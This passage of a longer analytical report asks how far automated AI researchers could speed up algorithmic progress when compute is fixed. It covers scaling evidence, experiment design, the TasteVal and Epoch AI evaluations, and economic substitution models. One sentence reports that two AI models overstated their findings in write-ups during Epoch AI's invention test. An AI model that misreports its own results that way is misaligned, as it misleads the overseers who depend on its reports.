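Some evidence suggests that small models have improved faster than this. Cunningham and colleagues mention that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Training time also falls when engineers use chips more efficiently, and Gundlach and colleagues don't count those gains, so the two figures may be compatible.

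Other work suggests that scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues found. They treated mixture-of-experts models as giving a twofold gain at any size, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with compute. The paper also cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small models but became counterproductive with enough compute, so a small test of that change would give a misleading result for the largest runs.

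### Whether small runs can still find them

An improvement that grows with scale may still be visible in a small run. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the Transformer as the main example of a "compute-dependent" advance, one whose benefits appear only with a lot of compute, and says such advances account for perhaps 99% of past gains. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer was well ahead even in tiny models, and that its lead widened with scale across a series of small runs. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, all the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. Nobody could have measured with so little compute how large the advantage would eventually become.

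Multi-query attention is a better example for Josephson. It reduces the memory a model needs, and its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had memory to spare. The benefit became obvious only as models grew. But a researcher could have calculated the saving in advance, and automated researchers would have time for many such calculations.

Kaplan's rule, which turned out to be wrong, shows how small experiments can mislead a field. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of the models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. At least two of these are mistakes of method that a more careful analysis of small models might have caught. More thought would probably have helped, but nobody knew about the error at the time.

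*Compute Requirements* also catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2. This suggests that useful research can be done with little compute, but the count covers only the experiments in the papers that introduced each idea, so it omits unpublished failures and most of the later work that confirmed the ideas in larger models. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. That could mean newer ideas need larger tests, or only that researchers had more chips.

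### Abilities that small models lack

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described "emergent" abilities, such as arithmetic with several digits, which larger models have but which nobody could predict by extrapolating from small models that lack them. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers, which can make steady improvement look sudden. For example, a test might give credit only if all ten parts of an answer are right. As a model's chance of getting each part right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of earning credit rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

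The dispute has since narrowed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews the later work, concludes that well-chosen measures remove some but not all of the irregularity. Performance on some tasks gets worse as models grow, and on others it falls and then recovers.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, measured how common such departures are by reanalysing published data on how task performance changes as a model's loss falls. The usual method transforms the scores so that they should lie on a straight line, but they did so closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Some of the other 61% may follow a different, predictable curve, but a researcher with only small models would have trouble knowing which. Average performance over many tasks is easier to predict. *Language models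 scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found a usable relation between this average and loss, and left individual tasks to later work.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by predicting in two steps. They use small models to predict a large model's loss, then use existing models to work out which abilities go with that loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same capabilities even if they differ in size, design and training settings, as long as they were trained on the same data. A company with fixed compute could therefore predict a loss from new small models and use its old models to estimate the abilities that go with it.

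The key extends only as far as the best model already trained, so researchers cannot use it to find out what abilities lie beyond that model. It also fails when the data changes, and Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for much of the recent progress in AI software.

### Faults in large runs

Some problems arise from the size of a run. Google's 2022 report on its PaLM language models describes about 20 sudden jumps in loss during the training of the largest model, which has 540 billion parameters. The two smaller models had no such jumps. To get past each one, engineers restarted training from about 100 steps earlier and skipped a few hundred batches of data.

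At least some of these instabilities can also occur in small models. In 2023 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind triggered two known kinds in small models by raising the learning rate, and the remedies that worked in large models worked there too. But the researchers knew which failures to look for because they had already appeared in large runs.

The hardware faults of large training runs are hard to reproduce in small experiments. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, an eight-chip experiment would fail about once in nine months. Engineers can simulate failures, but can't easily anticipate every way thousands of connected machines might fail.

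Testing software for large clusters requires many chips, but not necessarily for long. According to *Compute Requirements*, developing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many chips, took a negligible number of operations but used hardware equivalent to about 50 Nvidia H100s. A quarter of the innovations in the catalogue used negligible computation, some because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and so don't need a full training run to validate. Large-run faults therefore limit research less than the other problems do. A company can diagnose many of them during runs it would do anyway, and a fix often works for later runs on the same cluster.

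### Methods that need a capable model

Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 0.6% chance of including a success, compared with 96% if it solves the problem once in 20. Epoch AI suggests that training GPT-2 to reason or follow human preferences would plausibly have been a waste of time, though both methods became very important for much larger models. In its notes on scale dependence, Forethought adds that small models level off far below larger ones in this kind of training, but acknowledges that nobody has measured how the benefit of such training changes with compute as cleanly as they have for ordinary training.

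A researcher with only GPT-2 could have thought of these methods, tested them, and wrongly rejected them. Automated researchers would start from much better models, and could run many experiments on the same one without retraining it. They could also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of that model's training compute. These experiments depend on the model's capability, so they should need less compute as software improves. The reinforcement learning itself may still take long runs, and automated researchers still could not confirm a method that works only on models more capable than any yet built.

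### The argument over near-frontier experiments

These problems strengthen the sceptics' claim that only near-frontier experiments matter. Fixed compute allows only a fixed number of those experiments, however much algorithms improve. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI give a rough idea of that number. If final training runs took 9.6% of the research compute budget, the rest could have paid for about 940 experiments a year, or 18 a week, each costing 1% as much as all the final runs combined. More researchers would not increase that number. Whitfill and Wu built this idea into the one of their two estimates of σ that made compute and researchers look like strong complements.

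Davidson replied, in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, that the number of such experiments fell for a decade without slowing progress. The table compares growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite for recent years with those in a future where compute is fixed. It assumes that experiments grow in line with the world's AI computing capacity.

| | Recent years | Fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
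| Size of the largest run | 4–5 times larger each year | constant |
| Possible runs at 1% of that size | 18–34% fewer each year | constant |
| Possible runs of any given absolute size | 3.3 times more each year | constant |
| Cognitive labour | staff at leading companies grew 2–3 times a year | hundreds of times more |

If these rates had held for ten years, the number of possible near-frontier experiments would have fallen by a factor of 7 to 64. Progress therefore can't simply be proportional to that number. With fixed compute, the number would at least stop falling.

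But the growth in staff and in smaller experiments may have made up for the loss of near-frontier ones. Josephson makes a similar point in reply to Davidson, noting that leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which Josephson suspects is enough to reveal many compute-dependent advances. If compute were fixed, the growth in smaller experiments would stop too. Labour has always grown alongside compute, so the historical record can't show whether more labour alone would have been enough.

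The claim that progress did not slow also depends on how researchers measured it. If an invention's advantage grows with scale, larger training runs raise measured progress even when nobody discovers anything. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The series appears to gain 63% in efficiency each year relative to LSTMs, but nothing relative to ordinary Transformers, over which they assume it has a constant twofold advantage. Part of the steady progress in Davidson's reply may therefore have come from the growth in training runs, which would also stop.

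The strength of this objection depends on how much of past progress was scale-dependent. In its notes, Forethought uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates to calculate that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute actually grew, but would have doubled every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Most of the gain in the slower case still came from a single invention, the Transformer.

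### If the frontier stops moving

So far, each new generation of models has required researchers to predict results at a size nobody had tried. If compute stopped growing, the largest training runs would stay the same size, so a scaling law checked at that size would remain useful for later models of the same kind. Engineers would also stop encountering the new faults that come with ever larger clusters. As full-size results accumulated, extrapolation should become more reliable, although a new design or dataset could still break an old pattern.

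However, the gains available from existing ideas would shrink. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until T grows. At that point, researchers could run any number of experiments without making progress, because they would be short of compute for training the final model.

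This example takes the bias towards large runs as given, but researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected their runs to grow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that under a lasting limit on compute, researchers would look for methods that make better use of what they had, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Acemoglu's model describes this kind of directed invention, but how far it could go is unknown. Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This is some encouraging evidence, although the compute available for experiments had kept growing.

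The size at which the largest training runs stop growing may matter too. Forethought's notes suggest that each scale has its own pool of useful algorithms, which researchers explore only once they have enough compute for runs of that size. If so, a company whose compute stopped growing at 10^27 FLOP might still be able to find many improvements, and the slow past progress of small models would be a poor guide to its prospects. Nobody knows how large such a pool would be. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, expects strong compute bottlenecks but still gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, which is within the 10–40% range that Davidson gave for a similar event.

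## Choosing and designing experiments better

A fixed stock of chips limits how many large experiments a laboratory can run, but not how well it chooses them. If a laboratory did 18 near-frontier runs a week, the estimate for OpenAI, and learned something useful from only six, better planning could in principle triple its progress. *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress by AI Futures Project, calls this skill research taste, which covers choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results.

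### Choosing which idea to test

*Pseudocode for the model*, a design document for a simulation of automated AI research, treats taste as the number of ideas a team considers before it runs one. The team draws these ideas at random and runs the one that promises the largest gain for the researchers' time. The values of the ideas follow a lognormal distribution, so a few are worth far more than the rest.

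Suppose that each standard deviation on the logarithmic scale doubles an idea's value. The best of ten ideas will typically be worth 2.9 times as much as an average one, the best of 100 about 5.7 times, and the best of 1,000 about 9.4 times. The laboratory runs one experiment in each case, so the whole gain comes from thinking of more ideas and picking the best one.

This assumes that the team can rank ideas correctly without trying them. If the correlation between predicted and actual value is 0.3, the most promising of 1,000 ideas will be about twice as valuable as an average one, not 9.4 times. A team that considered ten ideas but judged them twice as accurately would do almost as well. Automated researchers that only produce more ideas will therefore help much less than those that judge ideas better.

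### Designing a test that separates explanations

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring an experiment by how much uncertainty it should remove. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If an explanation i has probability p_i, the entropy is H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, which for equally likely explanations is the number of perfect yes-or-no questions needed to find the right one. The expected information gain of an experiment is

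expected gain = H(before) − average of H(after)

where the average runs over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a laboratory has made 64 changes to its training recipe and the new model is worse. One change is responsible, and each is equally likely to be the cause, so the entropy is 6 bits. If researchers undo one change per run, the first run has an expected information gain of 0.12 bits, and they will need about 32 runs on average. If they undo half of the remaining suspects each time, each run gains one bit and they need six runs.

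They need at least six runs of this kind. Each run shows only whether the fault is still there, so it has two possible results and can provide at most one bit of information. In general, the expected information gain from an experiment cannot exceed either the uncertainty about the question or the uncertainty about the result. Researchers can therefore skip an experiment whose result they can already predict, because it would provide almost no information.

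Noise lowers the limit, so a test that gives the wrong answer 20% of the time provides at most 0.28 bits, and the same search would need at least 22 runs. Small proxy runs in *DataDecide* ranked pairs of datasets with about that error rate, using roughly 2% of the compute of a full-size run. If small runs could detect the fault equally well, 22 of them would together use less compute than one full-size run.

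Researchers can get round the one-bit limit in two ways, both of which take labour. They can read the code and logs first, and if that clears 56 of the 64 changes, they need only 3 bits to find the fault among the remaining 8. They can also measure more in each run, such as the loss on each type of text, so that a run has more than two possible results. But if the fault comes from two changes interacting, undoing half the changes at a time can mislead them. These calculations also leave out any explanation that nobody has thought of.

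### Stopping losing runs early

Many ideas look bad long before a training run ends. Successive halving, which Kevin Jamieson and Ameet Talwalkar applied to tuning machine-learning models in 2016, exploits this. Researchers train all the candidates briefly, drop the worse half, double each survivor's total training and repeat. The table shows this process for 64 candidates, with compute measured in full-length runs.

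| Candidates still in | Each trained to this share of a full run | Extra compute, in full runs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1/64 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 1/32 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | complete | 0.5 |

The total is four full runs, compared with 64 for training every candidate to the end. This assumes that survivors continue from where they stopped. Many training recipes lower the learning rate on a schedule tied to the planned length of the run. If the laboratory has to restart survivors for that reason, the total rises to seven.

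The method fails when learning curves cross. Suppose most candidates have a loss of 2.5 + t^(−1/2), where t is training time in sixty-fourths of a full run, and one unusual candidate has a loss of 2.3 + 1.4t^(−1/2). At the first check, when t = 1, the unusual candidate's loss is 3.70 and the others' is 3.50, so the laboratory drops it. The curves would have crossed at one sixteenth of a run, and the unusual candidate would have finished with a loss of 2.48, compared with 2.63 for the others. Khatri and colleagues found this pattern in reinforcement learning, where some methods that led early levelled off at lower performance.

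A laboratory can protect slow starters by making the first cut later. If it trains all 64 candidates for one eighth of a run, then halves the field as before until eight candidates finish, it uses as much compute as 20 full runs. That is five times as much as the aggressive version uses, but still less than a third of the compute needed to train every candidate fully. Hyperband, a later method, spreads the risk by repeating successive halving with different starting lengths. Random variation is harder to avoid. A candidate with a 90% chance of surviving each of six cuts has only a 53% chance of surviving them all.

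Ordinary software can carry out successive halving, so laboratories that already use it cannot gain its 16-fold saving again. Automated researchers could add judgement about individual runs, for example by recognising from the shape of a curve that a candidate is slow but promising. They could also monitor more runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) write in *Takeoff Forecast* that even medium-sized experiments at leading companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching. They guess that catching bugs beforehand, stopping runs once the answer is clear and keeping chips busier would together speed up research by 1.2 to 2 times. Researchers with superhuman speed and the best human judgement might multiply that by a further 1.5 to 3 times through better design, debugging and early stopping.

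These gains overlap, because a laboratory that chooses better ideas has fewer failing experiments to stop. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied together their guesses for all the ways such researchers could help and got a 417-fold speed-up. They thought this was too high and settled on 25-fold, relying mainly on surveys.

### How much better the best researchers are

In one of those surveys, conducted between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best people, rather than as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast. Experiment selection accounted for a factor of 3.25, which leaves a factor of about 1.9 for everything else.

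Real laboratories already employ some of the best researchers and presumably let them make many of the important choices. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that replacing today's mix of staff with only the best researchers would capture half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 2.5. Applying the same rule to experiment selection alone gives a factor of about 1.8. On these figures, raising every researcher to the best human level would be like nearly doubling the compute for experiments, which is useful but small next to a 900-fold increase in labour.

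Larger gains would need taste well beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland think experiment selection could eventually improve at least a thousandfold over the best humans, mainly because they see no sharp diminishing returns at the top of the human range. Eight friends' guesses about human differences are weak evidence for this. In the example where each standard deviation doubles an idea's value, an idea a thousand times better than average would be ten standard deviations above the mean, and no realistic pool would contain one. A thousandfold gain is possible only if ideas vary much more than that, or if better researchers can think of ideas outside the pool.

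### Testing the taste of AI systems

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems design experiments and interpret the results, separately from how well they write code. Its eight new research tasks cover topics such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall.

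Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who directed the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt served as the baseline. The main measure is a multiplier that shows how much less compute a model needs than the baseline to reach a given score. If the expert took 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

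The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results differed greatly between tasks. Among leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. Another year at the recent rate would bring it to about 37, so whether the trend lasts matters far more than the current lead.

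Final scores grew more slowly, doubling about every 15 months when measured from a deliberately weak starting solution, with no significant acceleration. Scores tend to rise slowly late in a run, so a model that finishes slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. This may explain some of the difference between the trends. It also means that a large saving in compute need not lead to a much better result.

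Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether more thought helps by not letting an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, sit idle until it had produced 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or its experiment had finished. The model often wrote down numerical predictions beforehand and listed when it would stop a run. It was 1.38 times as efficient as in its usual setup and cost 53% more, but the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no gain. Using newer models improved efficiency more reliably than making the same model think more.

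The efficiency measure leaves out the compute used to run the models themselves. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human expert. At the assumed price, forty hours on the chip cost about $100 of the $282, so nearly two-thirds went on running the AI agents. In a company with a fixed stock of chips, running the agents would displace some experiments. The displacement is large here because the experiments are tiny, but it would be negligible if the agents were planning a near-frontier run.

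Models may also be able to replace some experiments with predictions. Jaffe and Sherburn gave several models descriptions of 1,173 past experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict the scores. The models have now closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

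The transcripts show that humans are still better at some parts of experimental design. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea halfway. Although the model was estimated to be more efficient than the experts, it wasted compute that better design and earlier stopping would have saved.

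### Inventing a method from scratch

Models did much worse when Epoch AI asked them to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to discover a new training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had not seen. In the human method, self-distillation policy optimisation, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. Their write-ups overstated their findings. According to the full report (Owen, 2026), two newer models that already knew of the human method did better but still did not fully solve the task, so having the idea was not the only difficulty.

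Newer models explain little of the contrast with TasteVal, because Fable 5.1, a close relative of Fable 5, had a multiplier of about 1.7 there. The work itself was different in TasteVal, where the researchers had already chosen the problem, a reliable coding agent handled the implementation, and every submission quickly received a score on data like that in the final test. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the fall was not statistically significant, and the model was at a disadvantage because the experts had kept their scores.

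TasteVal also did not require invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component new to the literature. But none of the human submissions did either. Of those, 72% combined published methods and 20% followed an existing recipe. Carefully combining existing methods was enough to do well in 40 hours of chip time. Epoch AI compared its models with a method good enough to publish, which is a much higher standard than a typical research project would meet. It has so far reported on only one such method, so the 15% and 2% are early evidence about invention in general.

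Models seem to show a related weakness on work that has no ready-made score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. TasteVal would partly hide the habit of stopping at a first attempt, because models had to continue until they had used up their budget and could see from each new score whether they had improved.

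Companies still leave the open-ended choices to people. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute reports that people set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, even where AI systems propose and test their own ideas.

Successive halving and information gain both start from a list of candidates. They can help a laboratory short of compute choose better from that list, but someone still has to invent the valuable ideas on it. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the past efficiency gain at large scale to a single invention, the Transformer. Automated researchers with the abilities that TasteVal measures could greatly reduce the compute needed for tuning and recombination and still miss an idea as important as the Transformer.

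## Cheaper experiments and research that needs few of them

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could also use less compute for each experiment, or move its researchers to work that needs few experiments. Forethought relies on both possibilities. It argues that research needs experiments, and needs chips only to run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. They can also run more automated researchers, so both inputs to research grow without more chips.

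### How many experiments the same chips can run

Training efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose a company can run 940 near-frontier experiments a year, roughly as many as OpenAI can, and its training efficiency triples every year.

| Runs per year | Now | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reach a fixed capability | 940 | 2,820 | 25,380 |
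| Runs at 1% of the largest run's compute | 940 | 940 | 940 |

The second row stays at 940 runs because the company still uses as much compute as before for its largest run. Each run produces a better model than it would have a year earlier. If the company instead trained its largest models only to today's capability, using a third of the compute, it could run 2,820 near-frontier experiments, but its best model would stop improving. If it later returned to full-size runs, it would be using methods that nobody had tested at that size.

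In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where A is the level of algorithms and F is research effort. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed per automated researcher, both inputs grow in proportion to A, and so does F. The rate of improvement is then proportional to A^(φ+λ), and progress explodes if φ + λ exceeds 1, even with σ below 1. If the compute needed per experiment falls more slowly, so that the number of experiments grows in proportion to A^s with s between 0 and 1, experiments become the limiting input and the condition is φ + sλ > 1. For near-frontier runs s is 0, so the condition is again the original one, that φ exceed 1.

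### How fast training is becoming more efficient

Estimates of efficiency growth differ by more than a factor of ten.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Fixed-capability runs after a year, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 150 |
| Older estimates in Cunningham and colleagues | 3–3.5 times | 300–350 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times (80% interval 2–50) | 1,000 (200–5,000) |
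| MIRI, catching up with earlier models | 16–60 times | 1,600–6,000 |

Epoch AI's figure is higher than the older ones partly because it includes post-training, the stages after a model's initial training on text. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI identified the models that had reached each level of capability with the least training compute and fitted a line through them for 2023–2025.

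Such lines are based on few models and can be very inaccurate. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that would be an efficiency gain of about 240 million times.

Distillation also inflates these estimates, because researchers usually count the compute used to train the small model but not the compute used to train its teacher. A company that already owns the teacher does save compute when an experiment only needs a capable small model to start from. But distillation does not help test new ways of training models from scratch, so for those tests the 1.5-fold gain is probably a better guide than the higher figures.

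### The falling price of using models

The price of using a trained model has fallen even faster than training costs have by most estimates. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A summary of that work, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question in January 2025.

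This price also reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, neither of which lets a fixed stock of chips do more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove both effects. It found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, of which better algorithms accounted for about 3-fold. A two-year forecast that assumed a 13-fold gain each year instead of a 3-fold gain would overstate the total by a factor of about 19.

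Other measures of price have fallen far less. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that quality-adjusted posted prices roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. Automated researchers that think for longer about each problem could offset efficiency gains in the same way.

When running a model takes less compute, a laboratory can run more automated researchers on the same chips or free some of the chips for experiments. Reinforcement-learning experiments also need less compute, since they spend much of it running the model on practice problems. But a laboratory can't assume that all its experiments will become more efficient at the same rate. If running researchers becomes 3 times more efficient each year and small training experiments only 1.5 times, s is about 0.37. With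 λ at 1, an explosion then requires φ above 0.63, compared with φ above 0 if the rates were equal.

### Savings that soon run out

Speeding up code can increase the number of experiments much less than improving algorithms can. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a chip's calculations. If kernels run at 50% efficiency, perfect ones would only double the chip's output. A cluster that works 80% of the time at 50% of its top speed could run at most 2.5 times as many experiments, even if it worked all the time at top speed. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for five years, the same hardware could run 243 times as many experiments at a fixed level of capability.

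Automated researchers might find the easy savings quickly and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues report a test in which AI agents tried to make a fixed-capability experiment cheaper by speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending on inference and chip time. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run, and later models may get further before they level off.

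### Moving effort between lines of research

A laboratory may be able to replace compute with labour more easily than any of its projects can, because it can move effort between projects. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* works this out for factories. When wages rise, each plant replaces some labour with capital. Plants that already use a lot of capital also see their costs rise less than their rivals' costs do, so they win customers. The whole sector therefore moves further towards capital than its individual plants do. In the simplest version,

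σ_sector = (1 − χ)σ + χε

where σ is the elasticity of substitution within a plant and ε, the elasticity of demand, measures how readily customers switch between plants' products. The heterogeneity index, χ (chi), measures how much plants differ. It is the variance of capital's share of costs across plants, weighted by their size, divided by α(1−α), where α is capital's share in the whole sector. If all plants have the same capital share, χ is 0. If each plant uses only capital or only labour, χ is 1.

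For American manufacturing, Oberfield and Raval estimated an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 within plants and 0.5 to 0.7 for the sector. About a third of the substitution came from shifts between plants. Plants differed little in their capital shares, with χ around 0.1, but customers switched readily, with ε between 3 and 7. (In the full formula, spending on materials weakens the effect of that switching.)

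The sceptics took their elasticity of 0.7 from the 2014 version of *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, and that figure already includes these shifts. With α at 0.5, using a plant-level elasticity of 0.4 instead would lower the ceiling on the pace of research from 5 times today's pace to 1.6 times.

The formula can be applied to a laboratory by replacing plants with lines of research and capital with compute. The elasticity ε then measures how well progress in one line makes up for slow progress in another. In an invented example, half the budget goes to lines such as designing new architectures, where compute is 90% of the cost, and half to lines such as inference code, where it is 30%. This gives a χ of 0.375. The table assumes that σ is 0.4 within every line.

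| ε between lines | Laboratory's elasticity now | After labour becomes 100 times cheaper relative to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.40 |

Shifting effort between lines of research helps a great deal at first if the lines are good substitutes. The benefit fades as labour gets cheaper, because compute comes to dominate the cost of every line. In lines where compute started at 30% of the cost, its share rises to 87%. The lines then differ too little for further shifts to save much compute. Shifting effort can therefore raise the ceiling on progress, but it removes the ceiling only if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 1 or more within at least one line.

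### Research that needs little experiment compute

Theoretical research needs the fewest experiments. For example, the µP method for reusing a small model's settings on a large one came out of mathematical work on very wide networks. But showing that it worked still required training a large model.

Researchers can also improve the tools around a finished model, such as the software that lets it search, run code or check its answers. Epoch AI lists a rough estimate from 2023 that individual post-training improvements usually helped as much as increasing training compute 5 to 30 times. Researchers can try many such tools on an existing model. But the tools' usefulness depends on that model's abilities, and a tool that helps a weak model may become useless once a better model can do the same work without it.

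Better data may offer more. Epoch AI suggests that improving reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks on which models practise, might be enough for a software intelligence explosion, though it does not know how far this could go. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering text for initial training gives a one-time boost, but that AI systems could help design new environments. Automated researchers could write huge numbers of environments, but the laboratory has to train models on them to find out which ones are useful.

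Engineers can test faster inference code with little compute by comparing its output with the old code's. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is this easy to check. Faster inference lets a laboratory run more automated researchers but does not make each one more capable.

If Josephson is right that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate, a laboratory that moved most of its researchers to research that needs little compute would miss some of the most valuable discoveries.

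### One open route or one necessary component

Davidson argues that a laboratory can pick whichever route makes the best use of abundant labour, so one route that compute does not block would be enough. He calls this a "strongest link" view, unlike the "weakest link" CES function, where progress stalls when one input does. One candidate route is a "data flywheel", in which AI systems generate the data that improves their successors. In the formula's terms, he assumes that ε is high and that at least one line has an elasticity high enough to avoid a tight ceiling.

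Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which every component is necessary. If training involves two processes whose compute costs add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiencies of the two parts, A₁ and A₂:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each part uses half the compute and AI can improve only the second. Making that part 10 times as efficient raises overall efficiency to 1.8 times its starting level. Making it 100 times as efficient raises the total to 1.98 times, and no improvement to the second part can raise it beyond 2. The feedback weakens as the second part improves. A 1% gain in that part raises overall efficiency by 0.5% at the start, but by only 0.09% after the tenfold improvement. AI progress might therefore accelerate for a while and then slow down, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Their formula is a CES function with an elasticity of 0.5 between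 the parts, which corresponds to the row of the table above where moving effort helps least.

A spurt could still be large. If the part that AI cannot improve takes only 1% of the compute, overall efficiency can rise almost 100-fold before progress stalls. But Davidson's forecast concerns a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute. If that increase came entirely from efficiency, any necessary part that AI cannot improve could take at most 1/100,000 of today's training compute.

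Davidson is right only if at least one route keeps improving the abilities that automated researchers use in their work, without itself running short of compute. Tools around a fixed model seem unlikely to do this alone, while data is more plausible if laboratories can test new environments with little compute. The growth-spurt model describes what happens only if some component is necessary, AI fails to speed it up, and researchers find no way to do without it. Researchers have sometimes found a way to do without a slow component. For example, the Transformer's inventors replaced the LSTM's word-by-word processing during training with a design that handles all the words at once.

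Both views can therefore be partly right. Every part of a given training method may be necessary, but researchers can switch methods, so progress would stall on one method and resume on another. The strongest-link view then depends on whether researchers can find and test new methods without many large runs.

Concentrating on one open route also leads researchers to duplicate each other's work. If λ, the exponent for parallel effort, were 0.5, 100 times as many researchers would speed up that route only 10 times, even if compute did not limit it at all. The speedup would shrink as the easy ideas ran out.

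## Simulation in place of physical experiments in engineering and science

Several fields have already tried to replace physical experiments with calculation. Aircraft designers wanted fewer wind-tunnel tests, carmakers wanted to crash fewer prototypes, nuclear-weapons laboratories had to stop explosive testing, and drug regulators now want fewer animal studies. Their results give some idea of how far automated researchers could get by predicting the results of experiments they lack the compute to run.

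### Wind tunnels

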